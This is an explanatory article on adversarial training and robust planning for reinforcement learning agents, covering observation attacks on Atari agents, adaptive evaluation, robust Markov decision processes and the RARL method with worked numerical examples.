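# Adversarial training of reinforcement learning agents

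## What does adversarial training of an agent mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Adversarial training aims to make the agent more dependable. While the agent learns, an adversary searches for conditions that make it fail, and the agent then practises under those conditions. The adversary may change the friction of a floor, falsify a sensor reading or play the other side of a board game.

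There are two reasons to train an agent this way. The first is that agents usually learn in simulation, and a simulator only imitates the environment where the agent will later work, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. The second is that somebody may attack the agent on purpose.

### A walking robot

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard test environment, simulates a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The robot has seven body parts joined by six hinges. The *state* is the robot's physical situation at one moment, and the agent receives 17 numbers describing it: the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the speeds of all these parts. An *action* is a set of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The simulator then calculates the robot's state 0.008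 seconds after the previous one.

At each step, the robot receives a *reward* of one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for using large torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, but ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). A robot that walks at three metres a second for a full episode earns about 4,000 points, and one that falls after 100 steps at the same speed earns about 400.

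The sum of the rewards in an episode is the *return*. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned at once. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network does this job. The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its policy. For the walker it is high in mid-stride and low when the torso is already tipping over. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

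V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. A close relative, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent receives only partial information about the state, the process is a partially observable MDP. The walker is close to fully observable, since its 17 numbers leave out only its distance along the track.

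Two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, recur throughout this literature. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, which trains a network to estimate Q for every available action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits the benefit of changing the policy a lot in a single update. DQN needs a short list of possible actions, such as joystick moves, while PPO also handles continuous quantities such as torques.

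In games, an agent can train by *self-play*, which means playing against current or past copies of itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level this way, and AlphaZero later did the same in Go, chess and shogi.

### Four places to attack

An adversary can change the environment's *dynamics*, the rules that lead from one state to the next. For the walker, that could mean a slippery floor, a heavier torso or a shove. The set of dynamics the agent must be ready for is called an uncertainty set. The adversary can also interfere with the *actions*, so that the motors deliver torques the policy did not choose. Or it can falsify the *observations*, so that the policy receives a forward lean when the torso is upright. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a formal model of this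 last setting, the state-adversarial MDP, in which the adversary changes what the agent observes but not the true state.

The last place an adversary can act is among the *other players*. Walker2D has no other players, but a second robot added to the track could try to make the first one fall, using only moves that the rules allow. An opponent trained to beat one particular agent in this way is called an adversarial policy.

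The categories overlap mathematically. Altering the agent's torques, or adding an opponent with a fixed policy, is equivalent to changing the environment's transition probabilities. False observations differ because, as Schott and colleagues note, they affect what happens next only if they change the agent's decision. In principle, a policy can avoid the effect of a false observation by acting as it would have on the true one. A shove, by contrast, moves the robot whatever the policy does, and the robot then has to recover its balance.

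Some surveys, such as *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also include tampering with rewards. This corrupts the learning itself, which is a different problem from a properly trained agent meeting hostile conditions.

### The worst case as the goal

All these settings share one objective. Let J(π, ν) be the expected return of policy π when adversary ν is at work, and let N be the set of adversaries allowed. Adversarial training looks for the policy that achieves

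max over π of [ min over ν in N of J(π, ν) ]

The inner part of the formula gives each policy's *worst-case performance*, which is its return against the adversary that lowers that return the most. The outer part selects the policy with the highest worst-case performance. A policy's *nominal performance* is its return with no adversary present.

Suppose the walker can use one of two gaits and may meet one of three disturbances. The returns below are invented for illustration.

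| | Headwind | Heavier torso | Icy patch | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 5,000 | 4,800 | 700 | 3,500 | 700 |
| Careful gait | 3,300 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 2,700 |

The fast gait is better by 500 points on average, and the careful gait is better by 2,000 points in the worst case. The better choice depends on how serious a fall is and how often the floor is icy. If the other two disturbances split the remaining episodes equally, the careful gait earns more in the long run only when ice appears in more than about 47% of all episodes. Domain randomisation, a common technique that randomly varies properties such as friction and mass during training, aims to improve roughly what the "average" column measures, while adversarial training aims to improve the worst case, shown in the last column.

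The answer also depends heavily on N. If we add a fourth disturbance, a shove that no gait can withstand, both worst cases fall to nearly the same low figure, and the objective no longer distinguishes a good gait from a bad one. Schott and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the set of disturbances is so large that training produces a policy that picks every action with equal probability. Researchers therefore limit the adversary. For falsified observations, the limit is usually a *perturbation budget*, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the adversary may make to any one number.

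Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for a neural network in a realistic environment, so researchers usually train an adversary to approximate it. One common scheme holds the agent fixed while the adversary learns to lower the agent's return, then holds the adversary fixed while the agent learns to cope, and repeats. The agent therefore learns to withstand the adversary that this procedure found, which may be noticeably weaker than the strongest one allowed.

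### Why an agent is not an image classifier

Adversarial training came to reinforcement learning from image recognition, where researchers had found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Unlike a classifier's mistake, an agent's mistake affects the inputs it receives next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explained in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that when later observations depend on earlier actions, the usual statistical assumption of independent samples no longer holds. One badly placed foot leaves the walker leaning at an angle it rarely met in training, where its next action is likely to be worse. If it falls at step 100, it also loses the rewards of the 900 steps that would have followed.

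An attacker can exploit this by planning. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked agents playing games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. In the table-tennis game Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, so they attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another. Across five games, this did as much harm as attacking every frame, with a quarter as many attacks. In a second experiment, they tried to lure agents to a chosen target state and succeeded more than 70% of the time. A video-prediction model forecast where different action sequences would lead, a planner picked a promising sequence, and the attacker altered the current frame so that the agent would take the first action in that sequence. The attacker then planned again from the new position.

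Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found a similar effect of timing. They altered Pong frames only when the agent's value function was high, meaning the agent was close to scoring. Altering about 120 frames per episode this way seriously damaged the agent's performance, while altering about 125 evenly spaced frames had little effect.

The agent's behaviour also determines what it learns from. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if moving left looks like the best action, the training data come mostly from situations on the left, and if the preference switches to moving right, the data come mostly from the right. Unlike an attack on a classifier's training pictures, which leaves the same pictures in the set, an attack on a learning agent changes where the agent goes and therefore which situations it practises. In deep Q-learning, adversarial training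 can leave an agent unable to learn the game at all, according to *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

### The first attacks and the first retraining

The attacks that set off this research were simple. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took agents that had already learned four Atari games, using DQN and two other algorithms, and altered every frame before it reached the policy. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from image recognition. It calculates, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening would push the network away from its preferred action, and then shifts every pixel by ε in that direction:

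altered frame = frame + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 1, and in many cases ε = 0.001 was enough to cut the return by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered frame as a normal picture would erase the change. Perturbations calculated on one agent also harmed others trained separately on the same game, though less severely, so the attack did not need access to the policy it targeted.

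Within the year, two groups responded by retraining agents on such images. Kos and Song let a trained Pong agent continue learning with either random noise or FGSM changes on every frame, then froze it and attacked it again. Both kinds of retraining helped, and the agent withstood FGSM changes larger and smaller than those it had trained on. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, reports that agents trained at one perturbation size are robust mainly at that size. Kos and Song called their results preliminary and warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed. They also mapped which action the network chose for frames close to a given one. The map looked more fragmented after retraining, so retraining may have shifted the weak spots about as much as it eliminated them.

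Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, used DQN on Pong and Breakout and altered each training frame with a set probability. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents' scores fell and then recovered, and the recovered agents played almost as well as the originals on unaltered frames. At 0.8 and 1.0, the scores did not recover during the experiment. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts once the agent's memory of past play holds enough altered frames to learn from. This doesn't explain the failures, since the memory fills with altered frames fastest at the higher probabilities.

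Retraining helped a little. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, Zhang and colleagues report that it raised the agent's score under attack from −21 to −5, so the agent still lost.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Behzadan and Munir tested their retrained agents with FGSM, the same attack they had used in training, at the same ε. The perturbations were new because FGSM calculates them from the network under attack. A *fixed attack* is chosen without regard to the defence, while an *adaptive attack* is trained or designed against the defended agent.

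The difference follows from the max-min objective. Experimenters report the lowest return among the attacks they tried. The true minimum over all allowed attacks is equal or lower, so testing only weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In the table of gaits, an evaluator who tested only the headwind and the heavier torso would record a worst case of 4,800 for the fast gait and miss the return of 700.

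In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences against falsified inputs, even though the defences' creators had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so each attack had to be tuned to its target.

The same is true of agents. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 versions of one learned attack, differing only in their settings, against each of six defences. The settings that did the most damage to one defence were mostly not the ones that did the most damage to another, so an evaluator who reuses a handful of attackers is likely to overrate defences those attackers were not tuned for. They also tested every defended agent against 2,328 learned attackers. On the walker, with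 a perturbation budget of 0.05, a defence called WocaR-RL had the highest nominal return, 6,403, but fell to 185 under the strongest attack found. Their own method had a lower nominal return, 4,627, but fell only to 2,155. This is the same pattern as with the two gaits, although the exact figures are rough because each method had only three training runs and the standard deviations under attack were well above 1,000 points.

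This kind of testing takes a lot of computation. Evaluating the six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per environment, not counting training the defences or searching for their best settings. All 2,328 attackers belong to three families of attack, so a new family could still produce a lower worst case.

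## How can an agent plan for the worst plausible model of its environment?

When an environment has few enough states to list in a table, a planner can calculate the worst case instead of training attackers to estimate it. The method comes from operations research, where planners usually estimate transition probabilities from past records. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) that these estimates are often far from accurate and that the best policy can be very sensitive to them.

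A *robust MDP* specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, called the *uncertainty set*, instead of exact values. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. The planner's best single estimate of the probabilities is called the *nominal model*.

### A machine that can break

Suppose an agent operates a machine that earns points until it breaks. A broken machine earns nothing more, so its value is 0. At each step the agent can run the machine hard, for 10 points, or gently, for 5. Gentle running breaks it with probability 0.02. Hard running breaks it with probability 0.1 in the nominal model, but that estimate is based on few records, and the true probability could be as high as 0.3. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

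If the agent always runs the machine hard and the nominal model is right, the value V of a working machine satisfies V = 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, since the machine survives each step with probability 0.9. The values in the other cases are calculated the same way.

| | Chance of breaking | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, nominal model | 0.1 | 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) | 52.6 |
| Hard, worst case | 0.3 | 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) | 27.0 |
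| Gentle | 0.02 | 5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.98) | 42.4 |

An ordinary planner runs the machine hard, while a robust planner runs it gently. Running it gently lowers the return by about a fifth if the nominal model is right, but raises it by 57% if the worst model is right. The two policies have equal returns when hard running breaks the machine with probability 0.151, so a robust planner chooses gentle running only if the uncertainty set includes higher probabilities.

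### The robust Bellman equation

A planner can compare all the cases when there are two policies and one uncertain number, but larger problems need a recursion. Let P(s, a) be the set of plausible probability distributions over the next state after action a in state s. For any p in that set, p·V is the expected value of the next state.

The worst-case return after action a is a minimum over the distribution for the present step and the distributions for all later steps. The later distributions affect only the later rewards. If an adversary can choose them independently of the present one, we can take the later minimum first, which gives the worst-case value V(s′) of each next state. Only the present choice remains:

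V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of ( r(s, a) + γ p·V ) ]

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved that the equation gives the true max-min value under this independence condition. For the working machine, the equation becomes V = max(10 + 0.63V, 5 + 0.882V), whose solution is 42.4.

*Value iteration* solves the equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Starting from zero, the machine's value goes to 10, then 16.3, 20.3 and 22.9. The first three updates select hard running, and every later one selects gentle running. The value after n updates from zero is the worst-case value of a machine with n steps left, so running hard is the robust choice only when three or fewer steps remain.

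The procedure converges because the update is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses U and V differ by at most d in any state. For a fixed action and a fixed p, the rewards cancel and the two results differ by γ p·(U − V), which is γ times a weighted average of the differences and so is at most γd. Taking the minimum over p and then the maximum over actions preserves this bound, because if every number in a list changes by at most γd, the smallest and largest also change by at most γd. Each update therefore multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, and the equation can have only one solution. For the machine, 58 updates guarantee an error below 0.1.

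### Finding the worst distribution

Each update requires minimizing p·V over the uncertainty set for every state and action. The difficulty depends on the set's shape, and fast methods exist for the common shapes.

An *interval* set gives the probability of each next state a lower and an upper limit. The planner first assigns each state its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the lowest-value state and raising each state to its upper limit before moving to the next.

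A *total-variation* set limits how much probability the adversary can move between next states. The adversary does the most harm by moving that probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest.

A *Kullback–Leibler* (KL) set limits the quantity D(p‖q) = sum over s′ of p(s′) log( p(s′)/q(s′) ), where q is the nominal distribution. The worst distribution is

p(s′) proportional to q(s′) × exp( −V(s′)/β )

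so outcomes with low values gain probability and outcomes with high values lose it. The number β controls how strongly. Iyengar finds it by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

The invented example below has three next states and one uncertainty set of each shape. The interval set allows a probability of 0.45–0.90 for good order, 0.10–0.30 for worn and 0.05–0.25 for broken. The total-variation set lets the adversary move up to 0.2 of the probability between states, and the KL set limits the divergence to 0.149.

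| | Good order (worth 40) | Worn (worth 20) | Broken (worth 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 32 |
| Worst, interval | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 24 |
| Worst, total variation | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 24 |
| Worst, KL | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 24 |

All three sets lower the expected value by the same amount, but they would behave differently if the nominal model gave "broken" a probability of zero because no breakdown appeared in the records. The KL formula multiplies the nominal probability, so it would keep that probability at zero, while a total-variation set would still allow a breakdown.

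Nilim and El Ghaoui's earlier paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), reports that KL sets add robustness with almost no extra computation. Iyengar's timings, which used a quadratic approximation to KL sets, showed a larger slowdown. Robust and ordinary value iteration both needed roughly 150 updates, but the robust version took nearly twice as long with 500 states. With 2,000 states it took 650 seconds, compared with 136 for ordinary value iteration. Iyengar had not optimised the code and called the results preliminary.

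### Which choices can the adversary make separately?

The derivation assumed that the adversary chooses each distribution independently of the others. Researchers call this property *rectangularity* because the uncertainty set is then a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. If the set is rectangular *by state-action pair*, the adversary chooses separately for every action in every state. If it is rectangular *by state*, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked.

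Acting at random can be worthwhile when the outcomes of different actions are linked. Suppose the agent must pick one of two repair kits, where kit A works with probability p, kit B works with probability 1 − p, and p can be anything from 0 to 1. Always picking A fails every time if p = 0, and always picking B fails every time if p = 1, but choosing by a fair coin toss succeeds half the time whatever p is. If the set of models were rectangular by state-action pair, the adversary could make both kits useless, and the coin would not help. With sets that are rectangular in this way, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic.

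Memory can also raise the return an agent can guarantee. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) analyses a problem like that of the repair kits, in which the agent chooses a kit every second step and earns one point for each success. If p is either 0 or 1 and never changes, the agent learns from the first result which kit works. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of 2.37, while a policy that remembers the first result guarantees 4.29. If p can also take any value in between, memory no longer improves the guarantee, because every policy earns 2.37 at p = 0.5.

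*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) gave rectangularity by state its modern form and showed that the problem is NP-hard without any rectangularity. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

Grand-Clément gives a short proof that even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard. In the proof, a traveller moves between n cities along given roads and earns a point at every visit to the home city. The traveller makes no decisions. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities, subject to the rule that the probabilities of moving into each city add up to one. This rule links all the cities, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. The adversary minimises the return by delaying each visit home as long as possible. The return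 cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can reach this bound only if some route visits every city exactly once before coming home. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard, and calculating the traveller's worst case would answer that question.

Planning for the worst case can be NP-hard even when the uncertainty set contains only two models. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows this for finding the best policy that uses neither randomness nor memory of past states.

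Grand-Clément also proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case value for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting state only if the uncertainty set is rectangular by state, or becomes so after adding all mixtures of its members. Value iteration still converges for other sets, because the contraction argument doesn't rely on rectangularity. However, it converges to the value for a larger, rectangular set that contains the original one. That value is a lower bound on the original set's worst case, but it may be far too low.

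### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Suppose a robot crosses a field and walks back in a steady wind of unknown direction. A headwind on the way out becomes a tailwind on the way back. A robot that plans with a rectangular set ignores this link and prepares for a headwind both ways, which no steady wind could produce. The same problem arises whenever one unknown quantity, such as friction or the weight of a part, affects many states.

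Rectangularity also lets the adversary change its choice every time the agent returns to a state. Iyengar proved that this freedom does no additional harm to policies that ignore the past, because the most damaging adversary makes the same choice at every visit. It does hurt agents that could have learned from experience, since the best policy against a fixed but unknown model adapts to what it observes, as in the repair kit example.

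One reply to this objection is to build the links between states into the set. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes the transition probabilities as known mixtures of a few uncertain factors, so states with similar mixtures change together. If the factors vary independently, the paper's method efficiently finds an optimal policy that is deterministic. However, Grand-Clément shows that if rewards may depend on the next state, the best policy can require memory, even with two states, two actions and a single factor. Another model, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many states can deviate from the nominal model. This rules out the worst case occurring in every state at once, but finding the best deterministic policy is again NP-hard.

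A set of plausible models can be much smaller when it is fitted to data than when it is guessed. Iyengar sets the KL limit for each state and action at c/(2n), where n is the number of observations and c comes from a standard statistical table. With two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, c is 3.84. Suppose records of similar machines show two breakdowns in 20 steps of hard running. The plausible breakdown rate extends to about 25%, above the 15% threshold, so the robust planner runs the machine gently. With 20 breakdowns in 200 steps, the estimated rate is still 10%, but the plausible rate extends only to about 14%, so the planner runs the machine hard.

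If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, the policy achieves at least its calculated worst-case return with at least that probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), the working paper that preceded the article by Wiesemann and colleagues, gives this guarantee. But the 95% must apply to the whole model. If a planner fits separate 95% sets to 100 independent state-action pairs, the chance that all 100 sets contain the true values is under 1%. Raising that chance to 95% requires wider sets, which bring back some of the pessimism.

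In Iyengar's simulations, the agent had to decide when to stop a randomly generated process with 100 or 200 states. At the 95% level, the robust policy lost about 15% of its nominal return, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain why the loss was small. The results come from three simulation runs with plentiful data (about a million observed steps for the 100-state problems), so they don't show how the method performs when data is scarce.

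The planner can also soften the criterion itself. Instead of a fixed limit on D(p‖q), the adversary can pay a price β for each unit of it:

min over p of [ p·V + β D(p‖q) ] = −β log( expected value under q of exp(−V/β) )

A very large β gives the nominal expectation, and a β near zero gives the value of the worst possible outcome. In the three-state example, β = 28.9 gives 28.3, between the nominal 32 and the worst-case 24.

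Another criterion, *conditional value at risk*, averages over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst quarter. In the three-state example, that average is 12. The expected outcome is also 12 if an adversary can multiply any nominal probability by up to four. Risk-averse planning with this criterion is therefore robust planning with a particular uncertainty set, and the user still has to decide how cautious to be.

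### Robustness as a penalty

Some worst-case values can be computed by subtracting a penalty from the nominal value. In the total-variation example, the adversary moved 0.2 of probability from an outcome worth 40 to one worth 0, which lowered the expected value by 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. Whenever the best outcome has at least as much probability as the adversary moves, the penalty is the amount moved times the gap between the best and worst next values.

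Uncertain rewards lead to a penalty on the policy. Suppose the list of rewards for the actions in one state may differ from its nominal value by a distance of up to α. If π is the list of action probabilities, then

worst expected reward = nominal expected reward − α × length of π

where "length" is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. With two actions, a policy that always picks the same one has length 1, and a coin toss has length 0.71. The penalty therefore favours spreading the choice over several actions. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of penalty *regularisation*, and they often use it for other reasons, such as encouraging exploration.

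*Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works out this correspondence and extends it to uncertain transitions, where the penalty also grows with the size of the value function. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2022) studies a popular family of algorithms that reward an agent for acting unpredictably. It proves that their objective is a lower bound on worst-case return for a certain set of altered rewards. The result for altered dynamics requires modifying the reward function first.

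These results are useful because computing a penalty takes much less work than computing a minimum over models. However, the penalty protects the agent only against the set of models that corresponds to it. A bonus for random actions has no particular connection to changes such as a heavier torso or an icy floor, so an agent trained with it may still fail when they occur.

### How much data does robust planning need?

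Learning a robust policy might seem to require more data than learning an ordinary one, since the agent must prepare for models it never samples. Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, found that this depends on the shape of the set. They assumed a simulator of the nominal model that can produce a random next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions and a permitted error of ε in the value, ordinary planning needs on the order of SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. For a total-variation set that lets the adversary move a probability of σ, the number is on the order of

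SA / ( (1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, σ) × ε² )

This number of samples is never more than ordinary planning needs, and with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2 it is about a twentieth as many. At every step, the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst state with probability 0.2. This brings the worst-case values of different states closer together, so fewer samples are enough to estimate them. For sets based on the chi-squared divergence, which resembles KL divergence but uses squared differences, robust planning can need far more samples than ordinary planning.

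Both results concern how much effort it takes to find the robust policy for a given set of models. Collecting more samples from the simulator doesn't show whether that set includes the real environment.

### Why exact planning does not scale

Exact planning quickly becomes impossible as the number of observed variables grows. The walking robot in Walker2D observes 17 numbers, and dividing the range of each into only ten intervals would create a table with 10¹⁷ entries. Every update would have to solve a minimisation for each entry and each combination of six torques. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the robust Bellman update can be impractical to compute even when the uncertainty set is rectangular.

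A neural network can replace the table, but the agent must still compute the inner minimum. A simulator usually returns one next state at a time, while the formulas above require the probabilities and values of all the alternatives. The KL formula can work with samples, but if the robot rarely falls in the nominal simulator, a few hundred samples may contain no falls to reweight. The convergence guarantee also weakens. An exact update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, but fitting a network to the updated values introduces new errors, and the contraction argument doesn't keep these from growing.

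A realistic set of walker models is also not rectangular, because the torso's weight affects every transition. A rectangular approximation would let the torso be heavy during one step and light during the next. If researchers instead keep the weight constant over time and adjust the policy by gradient steps, they are no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. In Li's two-model examples, some policies can't be improved by any small change, even though better policies exist.

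Grand-Clément shows that for a fixed policy and a rectangular set, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. The adversary's actions are the choices of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train a second network as the adversary.

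## What does training against a learned disturbance agent do?

Researchers trained agents against learned disturbances well before deep neural networks became common. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (a 2000 conference paper, followed by a journal article in 2005), Morimoto and Doya trained a controller together with a "disturber", a second learner that pushed the system to make the controller fail. They took the objective from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that deals with machines whose exact behaviour is uncertain.

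### Limiting the harm per unit of disturbance

Suppose a controller has to hold a pendulum upright. Let w be the disturbing force and z the resulting error, such as the pendulum's tilt. H-infinity control looks for a controller that satisfies

total of z² over time ≤ κ² × total of w² over time

for every possible disturbance, when the pendulum starts upright and at rest. The number κ (kappa) limits the harm per unit of disturbance. If κ is small, even the most cleverly timed push causes little error for its size.

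The same bound protects against mistakes in the model. A pendulum that is heavier than the model assumes will tip differently from the prediction, as if something were pushing it. This push depends on the tilt, so an error causes a push, which causes more error. Suppose κ is 2 and the modelling mistake turns an error of size 1 into a push of at most 0.4. Each time around this loop multiplies the error by at most 0.8, so the errors stay bounded. If the push could be 0.6, the factor would be 1.2 and the errors might grow. The rule that errors stay bounded when this factor is below 1 is called the small-gain theorem.

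To find such a controller, Morimoto and Doya turned the bound into a game. They added κ²w² to the controller's reward at every moment, and the disturber learned to minimize the total. A push therefore helps the disturber only if it does more than κ²w² of damage. If the value of the state falls by D for each unit of push, the disturber's best push is D/(2κ²), so it pushes hardest where each unit of force does the most damage. A larger κ increases the penalty for using force, but if κ is too small, the game has no solution.

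On a simplified pendulum, for which engineers can calculate the H-infinity solution exactly, the learned controller and disturber came close to that solution. In a harder simulated task, the controller had to swing a pendulum up and balance it. An ordinary reinforcement learning controller did this in fewer swings than the robust one when the pendulum weighed 1 kg and had a friction coefficient of 0.01, as in training. When Morimoto and Doya raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded. They showed results for only one changed pendulum, so it is unclear from this test how far the robustness extends.

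### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to neural networks and more complicated simulated robots. Its method, RARL, trains the agent and the adversary in a zero-sum game. At each step, both observe the state, then the agent chooses torques and the adversary chooses forces. The simulator calculates the next state from these torques and forces. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game has the same max-min objective as adversarial training in general.

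Unlike Morimoto and Doya's disturber, this adversary receives no penalty for using force. Instead, the experimenter sets a maximum force and decides where on the body the adversary may push. Pinto and colleagues chose places where they expected the robots to be weak, such as the walker's feet.

Training starts with two random policies and alternates between them. The agent first learns from several batches of episodes against the fixed adversary, and then the adversary learns from its own batches against the fixed agent. Pinto and colleagues updated the policies with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. The adversary has to keep learning because an agent that always trained against the same adversary might learn to handle only that one.

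The force limit determines how difficult the game is. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary training, and with a very high limit the agent learns nothing useful. Pinto and colleagues relate the settings in between to conditional value at risk, in that a stronger adversary concentrates the agent's practice on a smaller and worse fraction of outcomes. This is an intuition, since they don't derive which force corresponds to which fraction.

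The adversary's learned behaviour is easy to interpret. When the pendulum's cart is still and the pole is leaning, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up further to stay under the pole and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the agent could respond by slowing down. Against a one-legged hopping robot, the adversary resists forward motion while the foot is in the air and counteracts gravity while the foot is on the ground, reducing its grip.

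### What the 2017 experiments found

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random seeds and compared them with policies trained by TRPO alone. The table gives the return of the best policy from each method with no adversary present, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
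|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three-part swimmer) | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Foot | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D (two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

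RARL's best policy was 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2D, but about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. The average over all 50 policies is more informative than the best one, and RARL had the higher average on all four tasks. Its results on Hopper also varied much less from seed to seed. Adversarial training therefore improved nominal performance on these tasks, although the max-min objective doesn't reward nominal performance.

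Pinto and colleagues tested the policies under attack by holding each one fixed and training a new adversary against it. RARL's policies kept more of their return than the TRPO policies did. Although the attack was adaptive, RARL's policies had been trained against attacks of this kind and the TRPO policies had not.

The last tests changed the simulator's physics and used no adversary. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum and the torso mass of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, and RARL's policies kept higher returns than the TRPO policies. When they varied friction for the same three robots, the TRPO policies' returns fell sharply and RARL's fell less. When mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better for most combinations. Pinto and colleagues reported the returns under attack and under changed physics only in graphs. The results date from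 2017, all come from simulation, and compare RARL with only one other training method.

### From forces to changed physics

The agents had practised against forces, but they also coped with a different mass. Pinto and colleagues explain this with the idea behind H-infinity control that an error in the model acts like an extra force. By Newton's second law, leaving rotation aside, a torso that is one kilogram heavier moves just as the original torso would if something pulled it down with 9.8 newtons and also resisted it with one newton for every metre per second squared of acceleration.

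Similarly, a sideways push can act like a loss of friction. Suppose a foot presses on the floor with 60 newtons. If the friction coefficient drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the floor can resist a sideways force of up to 30 newtons instead of 54. An adversary that pushes the foot sideways with 24 newtons reduces the remaining grip by the same amount.

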